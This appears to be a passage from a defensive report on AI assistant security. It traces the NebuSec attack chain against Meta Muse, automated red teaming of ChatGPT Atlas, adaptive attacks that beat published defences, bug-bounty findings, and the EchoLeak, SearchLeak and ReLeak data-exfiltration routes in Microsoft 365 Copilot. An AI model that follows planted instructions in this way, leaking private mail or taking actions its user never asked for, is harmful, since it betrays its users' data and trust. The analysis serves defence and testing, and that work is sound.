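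Muse can use email, calendars, shops and a shell, and it can write its own connectors for services that Meta doesn't support. It also has all three trifecta properties. Meta accepted this broad access and relied on controls outside the assistant to limit the damage if it is hijacked. The design is better than those of the four open-source assistants Pirch and colleagues studied, because it separates the security checks from the code that handles hostile text.

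But containers separate the two zones. Sheasha describes them as "two isolated security domains on one box", and both depend on the same Linux kernel.

### What NebuSec got through

On 20 November 2026 NebuSec, a security firm, published a laboratory demonstration in which one malicious web page led to control of a Muse user's virtual machine. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) and Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, describe what happened at each boundary:

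| Boundary | What happened | What the researchers gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in browser | Muse exported a malicious page as a document, and a browser flaw let the page run code | Control inside the runtime cell |
| Sentinel | It misclassified certain outgoing requests | Chats and memories, sent to an outside server with no approval prompt |
| Runtime cell | A flaw in the Linux kernel let the researchers' code escape | Root access to the virtual machine, including the credential store, saved files and Sentinel itself |
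| Virtual machine | The researchers showed no escape | No access to the server beneath it or to other users' machines |

The researchers needed only the browser and Sentinel flaws to steal chats and memories. They could also alter both, which amounts to memory poisoning without having to manipulate the model. They needed the kernel flaw to reach the credentials. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ больше нельзя верить. Одна веб-страница заставила Meta* Muse переписать собственные воспоминания* that the kernel exploits succeeded in more than 99.9% of tests, making this step far more reliable than a prompt injection that works one time in a hundred.

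According to Cornelißen, the researchers broke each of Muse's layers of protection separately, and no layer made up for the failure of the one before it. This account is more convincing than NebuSec's statement, reported by The Hacker News, that each control worked as designed, because the gateway let private chats out without requiring approval.

The shared kernel made the later layers weaker than they looked. Suppose an attacker who already controls the runtime cell has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each of three controls: the cell wall, the credential service and Sentinel. If the controls fail independently, the chance of defeating all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But a single kernel flaw that gives root access to the machine defeats all three at once, so the chance is one in ten. NebuSec built its kernel exploits with its own automated tool, which suggests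 that designers should not count on such flaws being hard to exploit.

Cornelißen recommends placing an outbound control outside the virtual machine, where root access inside would not reach it. The same reasoning applies to the credential broker, but a central broker would hold credentials for many users, and an intruder could take all of them. Meta's arrangement exposes each user's secrets to an attack on that user's machine, but one break-in does not expose other users' secrets. A central gateway that only filters traffic and stores no credentials would avoid most of this problem, so the case for moving Sentinel is stronger than the case for moving the broker.

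The damage a thief can do with a stolen credential depends on its type. A Google refresh token works only together with the operator's own credentials. If Meta keeps those credentials off the compromised machine, a thief would have to use the token through that machine and would lose access when Meta shut it down. A shop password that the user typed in works from anywhere until the user changes it.

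NebuSec says it reported the flaws and Meta fixed all of them before publication. According to The Hacker News, Meta had neither confirmed the fixes nor commented on the research by 21 November. TechRadar had found no acknowledgement either when it published *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* three days later. TechRadar reports no sign that criminals used the flaws, but that is only mildly reassuring because NebuSec did not say whether anyone had taken user data before the fixes.

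### How strong is the last wall?

Antipov writes that the researchers in the demonstration could not escape the virtual machine, whereas TechRadar says only that they did not demonstrate an escape. Either way, one team not demonstrating an escape is weak evidence that the virtual machine's isolation is secure, and Meta had already found problems with that isolation.

Isolation between virtual machines does not stop an attacker whose requests the system trusts, as a flaw in Meta's Muse showed. About four months before launch, an outside researcher reached conversations and access tokens on virtual machines that Meta's staff were using to test Muse, eWEEK reports. The system trusted requests labeled as internal, and after Meta moved the service to a new arrangement of servers, requests from outside could carry the same label. Meta shut the service down and fixed the flaw.

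Meta also found flaws in the virtual machine isolation itself. Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media obtained an internal post in which Meta executives described "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" before launch. KVM is the part of Linux that lets a server run virtual machines, and an escape lets someone inside one machine reach the server or its other machines. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports, based on internal documents and an anonymous Meta source, that at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user into sensitive internal Meta databases. At least one of the flaws was related to a KVM weakness that became known in July.

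The work to strengthen the system began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after the launch on 8 September. Koebler's source complained of "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This is one person's account, and Koebler notes that a rush of security work before a major launch is not necessarily unusual. A Meta spokesperson told him the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

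Meta's engineers patched the escape flaws, reduced what Muse could reach, and restricted the network addresses and ports that its host servers could contact. An attacker who escapes from a virtual machine ends up on one of those servers, and the fewer internal systems that server can contact, the less damage the attacker can do.

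## How do developers find flaws before attackers use them?

Meta knew about Muse's virtual machine escapes before the launch, as Koebler reported, so its engineers could start repairs before the public had access. To try to find every serious flaw that early, developers work out where an attack could get through, attack their own product, and often pay outsiders to attack it too.

### Threat models

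A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how they would do it and what should stop them. For an AI assistant, OpenAI recommends tracing how text that an outsider could have written might lead to an action with serious consequences, then naming the independent boundary that limits the damage. If the team can't name one, they have found a flaw before testing the system.

Dehghantanha draws these paths as a graph. Each point is a stage in the assistant's work, such as reading a web page or calling a tool. Each arrow between points records the attacker's technique and the conditions it needs, and some arrows carry a mark showing where a control could cut the path. The same method works for a hypothetical email assistant that can read and send mail, with an attacker who wants the user's tax return:

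| Step in the attack | Condition it needs | Control that could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker's email reaches the model | The assistant reads mail from strangers | A rule that admits only known senders |
| The model follows the planted instruction | The injection works this time | None that is reliable |
| The harness fetches the tax return | The assistant can open old mail | Narrower read access |
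| The mail tool sends it to the attacker | The tool accepts any recipient | A recipient check in the mail tool |

The known-senders rule fails if the attacker has taken over a friend's account, and narrower read access fails if the tax return arrived this week. The recipient check is therefore the boundary to test hardest. Testers can do this without fooling the model, by having the harness submit the forbidden call and checking whether the mail tool rejects it. This is an ordinary software test that gives the same result every time.

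The team still needs to run the whole attack, because the assistant may have another way to send data out that the table omits. OpenAI advises testers to hide harmful instructions in otherwise useful material and trace the attack to the affected system.

Some of the failures on OpenAI's list can happen without an attacker, such as an assistant repeating an action until it disrupts a service or runs up a large bill. OpenAI also wants the threat model to record which changes should trigger a new review. These include adding a connector, which is an obvious trigger, and moving to different servers, which is easier to overlook. One such move caused the flaw that earned the largest award in Muse's bug bounty.

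A threat model also helps testers decide where to spend their time by showing the paths an attacker could take, such as from a web page to a user's mailbox. Perplexity, an AI company, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack its Comet browser before launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that it used its threat model to guide the attacks and found four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. The firm says such flaws arise when developers do not treat outside content as untrusted.

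### Attacks by people and by programs

In manual red teaming, a person writes a hostile email or web page, watches what the assistant does with it and revises the text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* that automated attacks on language models tend to be slow and expensive and need a lot of tuning, and that skilled people routinely outperform them. But people are also expensive, vary in skill, and would have to start again whenever the developer changes the model.

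An automated attacker is a program that generates hostile texts, tries them on the assistant, scores the results and uses the most successful texts to write the next batch. Developers can run it overnight, and again after every update.

OpenAI trained a language model to attack the assistant in Atlas, its web browser. That assistant views web pages and clicks and types in the browser as the user would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the method as automated red teaming "powered by reinforcement learning", a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Each successful attack makes the attacking model more likely to produce similar ones.

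In one internal demonstration, the trained attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant read the planted email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. No private data leaked, so a test that measured only data theft would have counted this attack as a failure.

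OpenAI says its test attacker can steer the assistant through harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps. Testers who check only the assistant's next reply would miss these tasks. TechInformed reports that the attacker also uncovered a new class of prompt injection, which led OpenAI to issue a security update for Atlas.

The demonstration proves that the attack was possible, but one success doesn't show how often it would work. A trained attacker also misses some kinds of flaws. It learns to produce whatever its scoring rewards, and it works through the text that the assistant reads, so its training would not lead it to a flaw in the software that divides a server into virtual machines. OpenAI does not present testing with a trained attacker as a way to prove the assistant safe. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'"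 and that its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the aim as staying ahead of adversaries.

### What an attack success rate measures

Prompt injections work only some of the time, so testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Readers can learn little from this rate unless they know how the testers counted attempts and successes.

Suppose testers write 50 hostile emails and try each one 20 times, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. A developer could truthfully report a 4% success rate per attempt whether 40 emails each worked once or two emails worked every time. In the first case, 80% of the emails got through at least once. In the second, only 4% did, but an attacker who has either of those two emails can rely on it. The number of attempts per email also matters, because most of the 40 unreliable emails would have looked harmless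 if testers had tried each one only once.

The definition of success can change the result even more. Suppose the goal is to make an email assistant forward a private message, and the same 1,000 attempts give these results:

| What counts as success | Attempts that qualify | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model proposes forwarding the message | 80 | 8% |
| The mail tool actually sends it | 5 | 0.5% |
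| The mail tool sends it and the user sees no warning | 2 | 0.2% |

The 8% is the rate for the model alone, and the 0.5% is the rate for the whole assistant, including its recipient check. An operator needs both figures, because if it publishes only the lower one and later loosens the check to please users, the real rate could rise towards 8% without any change in the model.

Published tests differ in what they count as a successful attack. According to Nasr and colleagues, the developers of a defence called StruQ tested whether an attacker could make the model output a fixed phrase instead of the right answer. Other tests use AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated tasks that CaMeL's designers used, where an attack succeeds if the assistant takes a harmful action. A model might be more likely to print a harmless phrase than to forward a bank statement, so success rates from the two kinds of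 test are not interchangeable.

If a program decides which attempts succeeded, an automated attacker may learn to trick that program without compromising the assistant. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Testers therefore need to report how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes with the defence switched on.

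### When the attacker adapts

Many tests use a static attack set, a fixed list of hostile texts that worked on an earlier model. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but a real attacker who sees a text fail will try something else. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, studied how much this adaptation matters.

They took 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from jailbreaking a model. For each defence they picked the attack they thought most likely to beat it, from four families:

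- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, much as OpenAI did for Atlas.
- Search keeps the most promising texts and has a language model vary them.
- Human red teaming relied on an online competition with more than 500 participants.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original reports on the majority of those defences gave attack success rates near zero.

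Two of these defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, worked much better against static attacks than against the researchers' search attack. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on that request. AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. People in the competition also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

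One attack beat Prompt Sandwiching by making the hostile action look like a necessary step in the user's task. Reminding the model of the task didn't help, because the model was already treating the action as part of it. The defence had stopped the static attacks, but those tested only some familiar wordings.

These figures do not mean that 95% of injected emails will hijack a current assistant. The researchers tested each defence alone, whereas a deployed assistant should also have controls outside the model. They used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against comparing the results. They gave the attacker ample computing power to find out whether a defence could hold, not how much an attacker would need to break it.

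One well-known gradient method takes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to write an attack only 20 tokens long. An attacker couldn't send that many emails to one mailbox unnoticed, but could open an account with the same assistant, connect their own mailbox, practise there, and send the victim only the version that works. The operator might notice the practice, but only if it were watching for it. The study's generous query budget therefore seems closer to real conditions than a static list of attacks, at least for a popular product that anyone can sign up for.

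The models and defences in the study date from 2025 or earlier, but developers still report the same weakness. In its safety report on Muse Spark, a language model it released in 2026, Meta says the model, "like many peer models", is susceptible to adaptive prompt injection when it uses tools. Meta describes this as an active area of research across the industry.

To make its reported attack success rate convincing, a developer should state how long the attackers worked, what they knew about the defence and whether they could revise their attacks. A 1% success rate for a determined team that had a month is good evidence of security, while even a rate of zero for last year's list of hostile texts is weak evidence.

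### Muse's bug bounty

In a bug bounty, a developer pays outside researchers who report flaws privately. These researchers may have skills and ideas that the developer's own team lacks, and the developer pays only for results. Sheasha writes that Meta ran a private programme for Muse before launch, alongside staff use and red teaming, and opened it to everyone on launch day. The top award is $300,000, and a prompt injection that affects a single user can earn up to $130,000.

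By 2 November 2026, Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions, according to eWEEK's account of the company's disclosure. The average payment was nearly $19,000 per finding. At most about one submission in ten was valid, so Meta had to review hundreds of reports that contained no valid finding. For comparison, Meta (2025) reported just over $4 million in bug bounty awards across all its products in 2025.

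Meta described five of the rewarded findings:

| Award | What failed | Type of flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $300,000 | A server trusted a label that requests from outside could also carry | Authentication |
| $90,000 | A web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool, and Muse took actions that its safeguards should have blocked | Prompt injection |
| $90,000 | Specially formatted text got past the filter that hides one-time passcodes in email | Data filtering |
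| $50,000 | A malicious Android app could load an attacker's page into a privileged part of Muse's app and might obtain its credentials | Mobile app security |
| $1,000 | Someone with access to a Mac could misuse Muse's automatic updates to run code with the app's privileges | Software updates |

The largest award was for the flaw that exposed Meta staff's conversations and access tokens before launch. The authentication check relied on a label from a proxy, a server that passes requests along. When Meta moved the service, it added a second proxy, which let requests from outside carry the label too. The check itself may not have changed. eWEEK notes that Meta has not disclosed how many test machines the flaw exposed, what the tokens allowed or whether it revoked them.

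This attack didn't require a language model to make a mistake, so a red team could have sent Muse hostile emails for a year without finding the flaw. An ordinary test would have found it if developers had sent a labelled request from outside after the move and checked that the server rejected it. Other flaws do require testing the model. Reviewing every line of the proxy's configuration would not have shown whether Muse could distinguish its browsing tool's real messages from fake ones on a web page, so somebody had to show the model fakes to find out.

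The passcode filter needs both kinds of testing. It is ordinary software, so testers can feed it oddly formatted emails without running a model. But a hijacked model could use any passcode the filter misses, so the team also has to test what the assistant would do with one.

The authentication, Android and Mac flaws were all conventional, and they accounted for $351,000 of the $531,000 that Meta paid for these five findings. That two-thirds share doesn't show how many of Muse's security problems are conventional, because Meta chose which findings to describe, and the other 59 could have a different mix. Award size is also a poor measure of how common a type of flaw is. An authentication flaw that opens many users' machines deserves a larger award than an injection that affects one person, even if injections are far more common. The five findings do support the conclusion that each kind of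 testing catches serious flaws the other would miss.

### Why the number of findings says little about what remains

The number of findings, 64, depends on how many people looked for flaws, how long they spent and how much Meta offered to pay them. It therefore doesn't show that Muse has many flaws, or that Meta has now fixed most of them.

It also treats flaws of different severity alike, and even the developer can be unsure how serious a flaw is. The September flaw worked only if the user pressed "allow" on a security prompt, and Meta first rated it "SEV-2". The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* describes SEV-2 as the third-highest of five levels. Asianet Newsable calls it the second-highest, and reports that Meta later lowered the rating to SEV-3 and said the original was a mistake.

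NebuSec published its attack on Muse 18 days after Meta's disclosure. TechRadar reported that NebuSec had told Meta about the flaws beforehand, so some may be among the 64. But nobody could have told from the total whether such an attack was still possible.

Developers can estimate how many flaws a system has from the overlap between two independent searches. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, and five are the same. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about a quarter of all flaws, which puts the total at about 60. The general formula is the first team's count multiplied by the second team's, divided by the number that both found.

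| Overlap | First team | Second team | Found by both | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 20 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Large | 20 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 33 | 3 |

When two teams test a product separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many flaws remain. If the teams find 30 different flaws between them, the estimate might be about 30 left when few were found by both teams, but about three when many were. A developer that runs a bug bounty could make a similar rough estimate from how often researchers report a flaw that someone else has already sent in.

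The estimate will usually be too low because the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two teams will both tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap look large, while a flaw that takes months of specialist work may not appear on either list.

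## How is a flaw in an assistant patched, and does the patch hold?

A patch for an AI assistant tends to stop one attack without fixing its cause. Developers can usually block the route an attack used to take data out, but they cannot yet stop the model from following planted instructions. The clearest example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Researchers published ways to steal data through it in June 2025, June 2026 and December 2026. Microsoft fixed them all, but each time researchers found another way to take data out.

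### From report to disclosure

A repair often starts with a private report from a researcher. The developer reproduces the attack, rates its severity, limits the immediate damage, writes a test that will catch the flaw if it returns, and releases the fix. The researcher, the developer or both then publish a report on the flaw. Developers follow the same steps for ordinary software, but some steps are harder with a model because its behaviour varies.

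If a planted email hijacks an assistant one time in 20, a developer who tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never seeing it work, and may therefore reject a valid report.

Copilot adds another source of variation because it searches the user's mailbox, files and chats for material relevant to each question. A hostile email has no effect until Copilot retrieves it. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that his team at Aim Labs wrote an email relevant to many common office topics so that Copilot would retrieve it more often. A developer who puts the same email in a test mailbox and asks about something else might see nothing wrong. A useful vulnerability report therefore includes the hostile text, the user's question, the documents the assistant retrieved and the model version.

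The same arithmetic applies when the developer tests the fix. If an attack succeeded 5% of the time before the fix, there is a 36% chance of seeing 20 clean runs even if the fix did nothing. It takes 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. As a rule of thumb, if the attack fails in all *n* runs, the developer can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/*n*, so claiming a rate below 1% takes about 300 clean runs. Even then, the claim applies only to the wording tested.

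A fix in ordinary code, such as a recipient check in the mail tool, is much easier to test because the result does not vary from run to run.

Researchers usually withhold the details of a flaw until the developer has patched it. Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft completed the patch in May, and the researchers published in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Users remain exposed until then, but publishing before the patch would show attackers how to exploit the flaw.

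### Where the fix can go

Suppose a planted email makes an assistant put private text into the web address of an image. Some program then fetches the image from the attacker's server, and the private text arrives with the request. The developer could intervene in several places. The times here are rough estimates for a hosted assistant:

| Place | Speed | Coverage | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
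| Ordinary code that removes outside image addresses | Hours to weeks | Everything that passes through that code, but no other exit | Some legitimate images disappear |
| An egress rule that blocks unknown servers | Minutes to days | All traffic through that gateway | Some useful sites stop working |
| A classifier that looks for hostile emails | Days to weeks | Attacks that resemble its training examples | It blocks some harmless mail |
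| Removal of the image feature or of access to old mail | Minutes to hours | Everything that needs the feature or permission | Users lose it too |
| Retraining the model | Weeks to months | Many attacks through many exits, none of them reliably | Unrelated behaviour may change |

For a serious flaw, it makes sense for the operator to switch off the affected feature at once and restore it when a code fix is ready. Retraining is worth doing for the long term, but it is a poor emergency measure because the operator has to repeat the security tests on the new model.

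Meta issued a hotfix for Muse's Mac app within hours of a press report, which suggests that publicity can speed up a repair. However, a fast release leaves less time to check for side effects or for other ways to reach the same data. An app on a user's computer also stays vulnerable until the update arrives, whereas a change on the operator's servers protects everyone at once.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak let an outsider steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world zero-click attack on a production language-model system. Aim Labs' parent company told Fortune (2025) that its researchers had spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked.

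The email had to get past several defences. Microsoft's injection classifier missed it because the email's instructions seemed to be meant for the employee. The filter meant to remove outside links and images from Copilot's answers did not recognise every format. The user's browser would load images only from an approved list of sites, most of them Microsoft's own. One approved site, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch an outside address on request, so it carried the data to the researchers' server.

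According to Ravia, the attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the employee's mail and files. He knew of no setting an administrator could have changed to prevent it.

The approved list was an egress control that checked where the browser sent each request, but not what that destination did next.

### SearchLeak

The security firm Varonis found SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and describes it in a report that the Cloud Security Alliance republished. The victim only had to click a link to Copilot's search page, which carried text that Copilot treated as an instruction. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox, calendar and files and sent out what it found, which could include security codes. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that the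 researchers combined this prompt injection with two conventional web flaws.

The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag it, according to The Next Web. The data seems to have left Copilot through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advises administrators to look for abnormal connections to Bing's image addresses, and Bing was already on Copilot's list of approved image sites in 2025.

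### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, researchers from the team that had found EchoLeak published three more zero-click attacks in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), on behalf of Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team used AI to write and test hostile prompts. Like EchoLeak, each attack began with an email that Microsoft's injection defences failed to stop, but each sent data out by a different route.

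In one attack, Copilot put private data into an image address, and Bing fetched that address. In another, Copilot created a document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background systems opened the address while processing the file. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that this could happen after the chat had ended, so checking only Copilot's replies would miss it. The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs in an isolated sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outbound traffic, but the researchers got data out of it anyway.

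| Flaw | Exit | Earlier defence that failed | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | A Teams service that fetched outside addresses | Injection classifier, link filter and approved image list | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824 | Bing's image service | Phishing filters that trust Microsoft links | By mid-June 2026 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-78501 | Programs run in the code interpreter | Injection defences and the sandbox's network block | 17 September 2026 |
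| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124132 | Background processing of new documents | Injection defences | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124115 | An image address fetched by Bing | Injection defences | 15 November 2026 |

Cato reported the three ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico. Microsoft therefore took between 28 and 50 days to fix the sandbox and at least 83 days to fix each of the other two flaws. Both slower fixes involved services outside Copilot, which may have meant involving more teams and avoiding damage to more features.

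### Why another exit keeps turning up

All these attacks depend on the model treating data as instructions. If Microsoft stops Bing from fetching an attacker's image, the model may still follow the instructions in the planted email, collect the private data and try to send it. The attacker needs a new way to get the data out but can reuse much of the rest of the attack.

New features also create new ways for data to leak. An assistant that only writes answers can leak data through links and images. If it can also create documents, data can leak through any program that automatically opens them, and a code interpreter adds another route.

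In a blog post that borrows the title of Ravia's report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He expected the same problem in any system with the lethal trifecta. ReLeak is good evidence for that prediction because it reached the same kinds of data in the same product a year and a half later.

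The individual fixes may still have held, and blocking the Teams exit had some value even though data could also leave through Bing. Bing is more worrying because it was apparently the exit in SearchLeak and again in a ReLeak attack that Cato reported eight to eleven weeks after Microsoft's SearchLeak advisory. The two attacks may have used different functions of Bing, but a broader fix that stopped Bing from fetching any address Copilot had written would probably have blocked both.

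Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits when customers believe this. Its three working attacks are stronger evidence than its opinion, but they don't show whether Copilot has become harder to attack, which matters because an attack that takes a skilled team six months is less dangerous than one that takes an afternoon.

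Ravia proposes a rule that addresses the cause more directly: an email from outside the organisation should not be able to direct the model to internal data. Information-flow designs such as CaMeL and FIDES can enforce rules like this, but they would have to cover every program that handles the assistant's output, including those that process its documents in the background. Enforcing the rule would also interfere with legitimate requests, such as answering a customer's email with figures from an internal spreadsheet.

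### Did anyone use these flaws?

There is no public evidence that criminals have used any of the five. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild. ThaiCERT knew of no active exploitation of SearchLeak, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak.

Of these statements, Microsoft's carries the most weight because Microsoft runs the service and can search its records. Cato and ThaiCERT mostly have to rely on what others notice or disclose. Victims of EchoLeak would have had little to notice, since the researchers could also make Copilot omit the hostile email from its list of sources.

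### How serious is a flaw?

A severity rating helps a developer decide what to repair first. The most common public scale is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how much damage a flaw could do with how easy it is to exploit. EchoLeak scored 9.3, and ReLeak's sandbox flaw scored 8.6.

SearchLeak received two scores. Microsoft gave it 6.5, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assessed it as a 7.5. The records on CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) show that they disagreed about whether the victim had to do anything. In version 3.1 of CVSS, that answer changes one multiplier:

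| Part of the score | Microsoft | NVD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User action | Required (0.62) | None (0.85) |
| Ease of exploitation | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Impact | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Total, rounded up to one decimal place | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Microsoft's answer fits the attack better because the victim had to click a link. The NVD made its assessment on 8 June, when Microsoft's public description was a single sentence that did not mention a click. The Next Web reports that Microsoft also rated the flaw "critical" on its own separate scale, so descriptions of it as critical and as medium could both be correct.

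Neither score depends on how many people use Copilot or how private their mail is. The formula gives a total loss of protected data the highest confidentiality rating, whether the data is a canteen menu or a medical record. A score is useful for deciding which flaws to fix first, but it doesn't measure how much harm a flaw could do to a particular user.

Meta downgraded the September Muse flaw from SEV-2 to SEV-3 on its internal scale. The attack needed the user to press "allow" on a security notice, which supports a lower rating if most people read and refuse such notices rather than approve them out of habit. But even if only 5% of 100,000 users who reached the malicious page pressed "allow", 5,000 people's private emails and files would be at risk.

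A developer may have good reason to lower a flaw's severity rating, such as finding that another control blocks the attack. Outsiders can judge that decision only if the developer discloses what it found.

### Judging a claimed fix

Meta has said that its classifiers catch one attack technique and 100 variations of it. This is better than testing only the original attack, but still weak evidence that the problem is solved.

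If the classifiers caught all 100 variations, and those were a random sample of everything attackers might try, the 3/*n* rule would allow a miss rate of up to about 3%. But attackers look for wordings that the classifiers miss rather than choosing at random, as they did in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. It also matters who wrote the 100 variations and whether Meta trained the classifiers on them, because a classifier may do well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones.

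Meta did not publish the classifiers' false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages they wrongly flag. The result is hard to interpret without it, because a classifier that flagged every message would also catch all 100 variations.

Even a low false-positive rate can cause trouble when attacks are rare. If 10 out of a million incoming emails are hostile, a classifier that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will block about 1,000 harmless emails. Only about 1% of its alarms will be real. The developer will then be under pressure to make the classifier less sensitive, and the announced detection rate may no longer apply.

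The developer would make a more convincing claim by reporting results against adaptive attackers and explaining what happens when the classifier misses an attack. The developer can simulate a miss by switching the classifier off in a test account and checking whether private data can still leak. If it can, the fix depends entirely on detection.

A patch may block new attacks without removing instructions that earlier ones planted in the assistant's memory, so the operator also has to check the memory and delete any it finds. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a one-click flaw in the consumer version of Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the attack could also plant instructions in the assistant's memory, where they survived password changes and the end of the user's session.

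### What a CVE entry tells users

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public system that gives each reported flaw its own number. For software that people install, a CVE entry is often useful because it lists the affected versions. An administrator can compare them with the version in use and update if necessary.

Copilot users have no version number to compare against a list of affected versions. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the EchoLeak record, lists the affected version as a dash. The SearchLeak entry is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service", which means the flawed software runs only on the provider's servers. According to Microsoft's entry for the CoSnitch flaw, customers don't need to take any action.

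Such an entry confirms that the provider acknowledged a flaw and gives researchers and journalists a common name for it. It may also describe the flaw's type and severity. It generally omits when the flaw first appeared, how long it remained open and whether anyone reached users' data. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the SearchLeak advisory, describes the flaw in one sentence as "command injection", the category for software that fails to neutralise special characters in a command. That label may fit the web flaws in the chain, but readers could wrongly infer from it that careful filtering would fix the prompt injection too.

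A flaw can be assigned a number before its description is published. Two of ReLeak's three entries were still marked "reserved" when Infosecurity Magazine reported on them, after Microsoft had fixed both flaws. Anyone who looked them up would have found a number but no description, so the researchers' report was more useful to customers than the official record.

"No action required" also applies only to the fix itself. ThaiCERT suggests that administrators look for suspicious Copilot links and review which files each employee can open. The access review is worthwhile even if nobody exploited SearchLeak, because narrower access limits what the next flaw can expose.

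Counting CVEs is a poor way to compare providers, because a provider that fixes its service without requesting CVE numbers will have fewer on record, whether or not its assistant is safer. Microsoft disclosed three other Copilot flaws on 7 May 2026, all fixed on its own servers, and Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) links the disclosure to the company's policy of publishing cloud flaws.

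### When users have to install the patch

A hosted assistant's operator can update its servers once and protect every customer, including those who never read security news. Customers usually can't inspect the change or return to the old version, so they have to trust that the fix works. They may notice it only when a feature disappears or the assistant behaves differently.

OpenClaw users, by contrast, run the software themselves. They can read its code, choose which version to install and test an update before using it. But a fix protects only those who install it. If 10% of the remaining vulnerable users update each week, 35% of the original group will still be vulnerable after ten weeks. Publishing the fix can put them at greater risk, because attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. A CVE entry with version numbers is useful to these users if they see it.

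OpenClaw users also have to manage third-party add-ons, called skills. Once installed, a malicious skill can do harm without exploiting a flaw in OpenClaw, because skills can supply both code and instructions for the model. VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills, so this is a practical problem, but that count doesn't show how many people installed them.

Updating OpenClaw will not necessarily remove a malicious skill or undo what it has done. Updating a safe skill can even make it malicious, if an attacker takes over the developer's account and publishes a hostile version. It therefore makes sense to install OpenClaw's own security fixes immediately, but doing the same with skill updates is risky. A cautious user would install few skills, keep each at a version they have checked, and read what changed before updating.

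## What must be logged, and how is an intrusion detected?

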